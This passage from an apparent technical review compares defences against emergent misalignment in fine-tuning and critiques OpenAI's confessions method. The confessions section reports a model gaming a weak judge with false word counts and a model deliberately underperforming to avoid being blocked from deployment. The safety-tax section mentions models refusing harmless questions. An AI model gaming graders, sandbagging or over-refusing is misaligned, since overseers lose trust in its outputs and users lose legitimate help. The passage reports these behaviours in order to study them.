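- Interleaving mixes in safe answers to general questions, usually 5% extra data. An improved version, Interleaving++, selects the safe examples with the help of deliberately misaligned models and leaves out refusals.
- On-policy interleaving uses safe answers that the original model wrote.

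A language model judged the answers. The table averages the 7-billion-parameter results over the four datasets. The third column gives the share of answers in the customer's domain that show the trained behaviour. A high figure is good because it means the defence did not stop the model from learning its task.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Learned the narrow task | Incoherent on general questions |
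|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% | 1.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| Steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Interleaving, 5% | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving++, 5% | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| On-policy interleaving, 5% | 2.4% | 37.2% | 12.9% |

Each dataset had only one run per method, so small differences mean little. Results were similar for the 32-billion-parameter model, where inoculation prompting lowered broad misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5% on average but also lowered learning of the narrow task from 44.4% to 31.7%.

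No single KL weight suited all the data. Setting λ = 0.03 cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% on code with almost no loss of learning, but only from 25.3% to 18.4% on legal advice. Raising λ to 0.1 on legal advice cut misalignment to 3.0%, but learning dropped from 22.7% to 9.2%.

The harder test of a defence is a harmless task that requires unfamiliar behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues built one called OpSwap, which redefines the arithmetic operators. The first hard tier swaps plus and times, so the model has to learn that 4 + 2 is 8. The second also swaps minus and divide, and the third rotates all four operators. The researchers also used questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

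| Training | Normal arithmetic | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 48.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| Interleaving, 5% | 36.2 | 29.4 | 36.7 | 37.0 | 43.9 |

With the KL penalty, the model scored the same on the three hard tiers as it did before fine-tuning, but in Faroese it scored 3 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. These results also come from single runs. Kaczér and colleagues later repeated the Faroese test five times for some methods, and ordinary fine-tuning varied by about 0.7 points between runs. They didn't repeat it with the KL penalty, but a 3-point lead is probably more than chance.

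### Is the arithmetic failure a moved optimum?

A KL penalty on the training examples must move the optimum when the task requires answers the original model would rarely give. That shift may or may not be large enough to explain a score of zero.

Take a single choice between two tokens, where the original model gives the correct one probability q and the trained model gives it p. The stated loss is

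−log p + λ[p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + 1/(λp).

At λ = 0.1, the correct token gets a probability of about 0.97 if the original model gave it one in a thousand, and about 0.69 if one in a million. The paper's notation does not specify the direction of the divergence, and if it is the reverse of the one assumed here, the probability is about 0.91 in both cases.

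OpSwap problems need at most three steps. If each step contains one such surprising token, a model at the optimum would get all three right about 91% of the time in the first case and 32% in the second. Even the second figure would only reduce a score of 30% to about 10%. So the stated loss, interpreted token by token, doesn't easily explain a score of zero.

A small difference in the code could explain this, such as averaging the task loss over the tokens of an answer but summing the KL term over them. This is an easy mistake to make because a standard setting of PyTorch's KL divergence function divides by the number of examples, not the number of tokens. For a 50-token answer, the effective KL weight would be 5 instead of 0.1.

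| Original probability of the correct token | Best probability at weight 0.1 | Best probability at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| One in a million | 0.69 | 0.02 |

At a weight of 5, getting three such tokens right would be practically impossible. The optimum would then have moved all the way back to ordinary arithmetic, even though the designers would have chosen a nominal weight fifty times smaller.

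Kaczér and colleagues don't state whether they sum or average the KL term. The Faroese result is some evidence against summing, because a penalty that strong would probably have hurt performance there too. But it isn't decisive, because the Faroese answers are phrases from a given passage. The original model may have assigned them fairly high probability and scored zero only because it phrased its answers differently.

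Another possibility is that training ended too soon. The model made one pass through the data, and a real network has to learn the new rule rather than adjust each token separately. A penalty could slow this learning even if a model at the optimum would follow the rule. The reported scores can't distinguish between these explanations. They also cover only one KL weight, so they don't show whether the model would have learned with a smaller one.

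### The same defences in reinforcement learning

Kaczér and colleagues also used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 school mathematics problems, with three runs per method. Without any defence, accuracy on 100 new problems rose from 66.3% to 90.7%.

| Defence added to GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steering, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| Steering, strength 5 | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
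| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 61.3% |
| Interleaving, 5% | 91.3% |

Steering did the most damage, even though it changes no term in the objective. Reinforcement learning can reward only correct answers that the model produces itself, whereas supervised training supplies them in the data. With the evil vector switched on, the model answered 0% of training problems correctly at strength 1 and 11% at strength 5, so it had little to learn from. The outcome also varied between runs by about 10 points either way.

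A shift in the optimum can't explain the last KL result either. The original model has zero divergence from itself, so the best policy under the penalty must earn at least as much reward on the training problems as the original model. At β = 1, the trained model averaged 6.04 points on the new problems, against 6.49 for the original, and got fewer answers right. With only 100 problems, the drop may be partly chance. If it is real, either training fell short of the optimum or what the model learned transferred badly to the new problems.

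### Why safe examples interfere less

The KL penalty in these experiments is computed on the same prompts as the task loss. On an OpSwap problem, the task loss is lowest if the model answers 8, but the penalty is lowest if it still answers 6. Interleaved safe data use different prompts, so a sufficiently flexible model can fit both the safe data and the task data. By the common-minimiser result, both losses then reach their minimum at the optimum of the combined objective.

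A KL penalty can have the same advantage if the developer measures it on other prompts. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* used one to preserve behaviour outside medicine, and the resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Kaczér and colleagues point out that this solution was fragile. It had a higher loss on the training data than the broadly misaligned solution, and a little more training without the penalty brought the broad misalignment back.

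*Selective Generalization* found that mixing in alignment data was not enough to prevent misalignment, while a KL penalty measured on those data beat more sophisticated methods. Kaczér and colleagues' penalty acts on different prompts, so their seemingly opposite result does not contradict this one. With on-policy interleaving, where the safe answers come from the original model, mixing in data is nearly the same as applying a KL penalty on the safe prompts. This is because training on those answers minimises, on average, the forward KL divergence from the original model on those prompts.

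Adding more safe data can make a model less coherent. Raising the share of interleaved data from 5% to 20% lowered broad misalignment from 2.2% to 1.2% but raised incoherent answers from 18.5% to 29.6%. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the safe examples may sometimes conflict with the customer's domain. The choice of examples matters, since Interleaving++ and on-policy interleaving both produced less incoherence than fine-tuning with no defence. On the 32-billion-parameter model, on-policy interleaving kept incoherence below 5% on all four datasets.

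The prompts also have to cover the behaviour the developer wants to protect. According to Kaczér and colleagues, *Persona Features* found that safe answers from the same domain could largely prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code when they made up 10% of the data. With medical misinformation, emergent misalignment still occurred when half the data was safe answers.

### An average can hide individual failures

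Mixed-in data and most safety losses control an average over many prompts, as does Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023). Safe RLHF trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, then uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) object in *Beyond Average Safety* that a model can meet such a limit while getting much worse on some prompts. For each safety prompt i, they define the degradation Δᵢ as how much fine-tuning has increased the model's loss on the desired answer. A degradation of 1 means the answer has become 2.7 times less likely.

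Their proposition applies to degradations that are never negative. Even when the average degradation is limited to μ, degradation can exceed a larger threshold τ on any share α of the prompts, provided that ατ is less than μ. For example, with an average limit of 0.1, 9% of prompts can get worse by 1.1 while the rest stay the same, because the average is then 0.09 × 1.1 = 0.099.

The proposition is correct but less alarming than it may sound, because Markov's inequality implies that at most μ/τ of the prompts can get worse by more than τ. In the example, no more than 10% can get worse by more than 1, so limiting the average also limits how often large failures happen. The real danger is that improvements on some prompts can cancel out degradation on others. If half the prompts get worse by 2 and the other half get better by 2, the average degradation is zero, which satisfies the limit even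 though half the prompts got worse.

Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of prompts that get noticeably worse. Their chance constraint is

(number of prompts with Δᵢ > τ)/n ≤ α,

with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. A count has no useful gradient, so they replace each 0 or 1 in it with max(0, 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ)), which is never smaller. Meeting the new limit thus guarantees that the model meets the original one.

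In the main experiments β is 10, which simplifies the replacement to 10·max(0, Δᵢ). The constraint that the code enforces is then

average of max(0, Δᵢ) ≤ 0.005.

This is also a limit on an average, but unlike the usual one, it is very strict, and improvements on some prompts don't offset declines on others. It also counts every decline equally, whether slight or severe.

The training step follows the ordinary task step as closely as possible while keeping the model within the limit, to first order. With exact gradients, training can stop only at points within the limit where the task gradient is zero, or at points exactly at the limit where a positive multiple of the safety gradient balances the task gradient. These are the KKT conditions, so the step does not create the extra stopping points that SafeGrad does.

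Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three models and three tasks, with harmful examples making up half of the fine-tuning data. The table gives the results for Qwen-3.5-4B. All are averages over three runs, except those for the starting model. AsFT penalises weight changes that depart from the direction of earlier safety training.

| Method | Sentiment: harmful answers | Sentiment: accuracy | Mathematics: harmful answers | Mathematics: accuracy |
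|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint kept harmful answers near the starting level, as intended. The pattern was similar for the other two models. The constraint reduced performance very little on sentiment, but it lowered accuracy in mathematics by 37 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

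Most of that drop in mathematics score does not seem to come from failing to learn the harmful examples. With only 5% harmful data, the constrained model scored 39.5% in mathematics, against 66.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad scored 62.3%, and 41.5% of its answers were harmful, compared with 38.6% under the constraint. The limit may be so strict that it blocks useful changes, or training may not have found the best model the limit allows.

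The main comparisons don't include the same training step with an ordinary average limit, so they can't show that limiting individual prompts caused the improvement. A side test with β = 1 comes close to this comparison, because the constraint then behaves much more like an ordinary average, though it also requires the safe answers to become more likely than before. On sentiment, this version gave harmful answers to 30.3% of prompts, compared with 32.0% at β = 10, and its worst answers were slightly less harmful.

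A limit on degradation also preserves whatever the starting model does badly. As downloaded, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 55.3% of test prompts. After the "safety" training that preceded the experiment, the rate was 78.6%, and the constraint kept it at about that level.

### Rewarding honesty separately

Developers can also separate two aims by giving each its own output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers the user and then, on request, writes a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and identifies any it broke. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

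By design, the honesty reward applies only to the confession and is not added to the reward for the answer. If training summed the two rewards, an answer with one glaring fault might score higher than a subtly flawed one, because the glaring fault is easier to confess. Keeping the rewards separate removes that incentive, and it also means that admitting to cheating doesn't lower the reward for the answer.

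OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge for both rewards. The task required sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after each sentence. But its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

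*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the different odds in the two tasks. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a lie might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that can show how it cheated will convince the judge more often, so honesty earns more. By the same reasoning, honesty would earn less wherever a denial convinces the judge more often than the truth does.

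Although the confession and the answer are rewarded separately, Barak and colleagues note that both come from the same weights. They count this as an advantage because the model has access to its own earlier reasoning. But every update meant to improve the confession also changes the network that writes the answers. A model flexible enough to treat the two as unrelated tasks could be optimal at both, and its best answers would be the same as without confessions. In a real network, training on confessions might make the answers more honest, make cheating more routine, or have no noticeable effect.

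The right test is to compare the model's main answers with those of a model that had the same training without confessions. OpenAI trained such a control model but didn't report a result for the main answers in its announcement. In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model more likely to admit bad behaviour in most tests, but apparently less likely in a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment.

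### What safety training costs reasoning models

Safety training can damage a reasoning model's ability to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. This measure includes the whole drop, whatever its cause.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affected the reasoning accuracy of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained the model for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, each response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the responses contain long chains of thought. Reasoning accuracy is the average over two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

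| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, the model reasoned worse than the model it was built from. The loss in this stage had no task term, so it didn't penalize the model for reasoning worse. These results therefore don't show how much reasoning ability a model would lose if it were trained on a weighted sum of reasoning and safety terms, or that the two aims must conflict.

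The short, fixed thoughts may explain much of the damage, since they could teach the model to stop thinking early on every question. The model may also lose some accuracy by refusing harmless questions. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) scores such refusals separately so that they don't inflate a model's safety score, but Huang and colleagues do not report them.

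Short reasoning need not be harmful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability, and another method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspect that data resembling the model's own output does less damage. Their DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, whose examples came from a related DeepSeek model. Its share of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

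Ordinary safety training also hurt performance in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments. Before any harmful data was introduced, it lowered accuracy on 200 school math problems from 28.0% to 17.0% for the smaller Qwen model and from 38.0% to 25.0% for the larger one. Llama's accuracy fell by only 1 percentage point.

Safety training sometimes lowers a model's accuracy without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues trained a third reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA accuracy fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, a loss of 16 questions out of 198, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.
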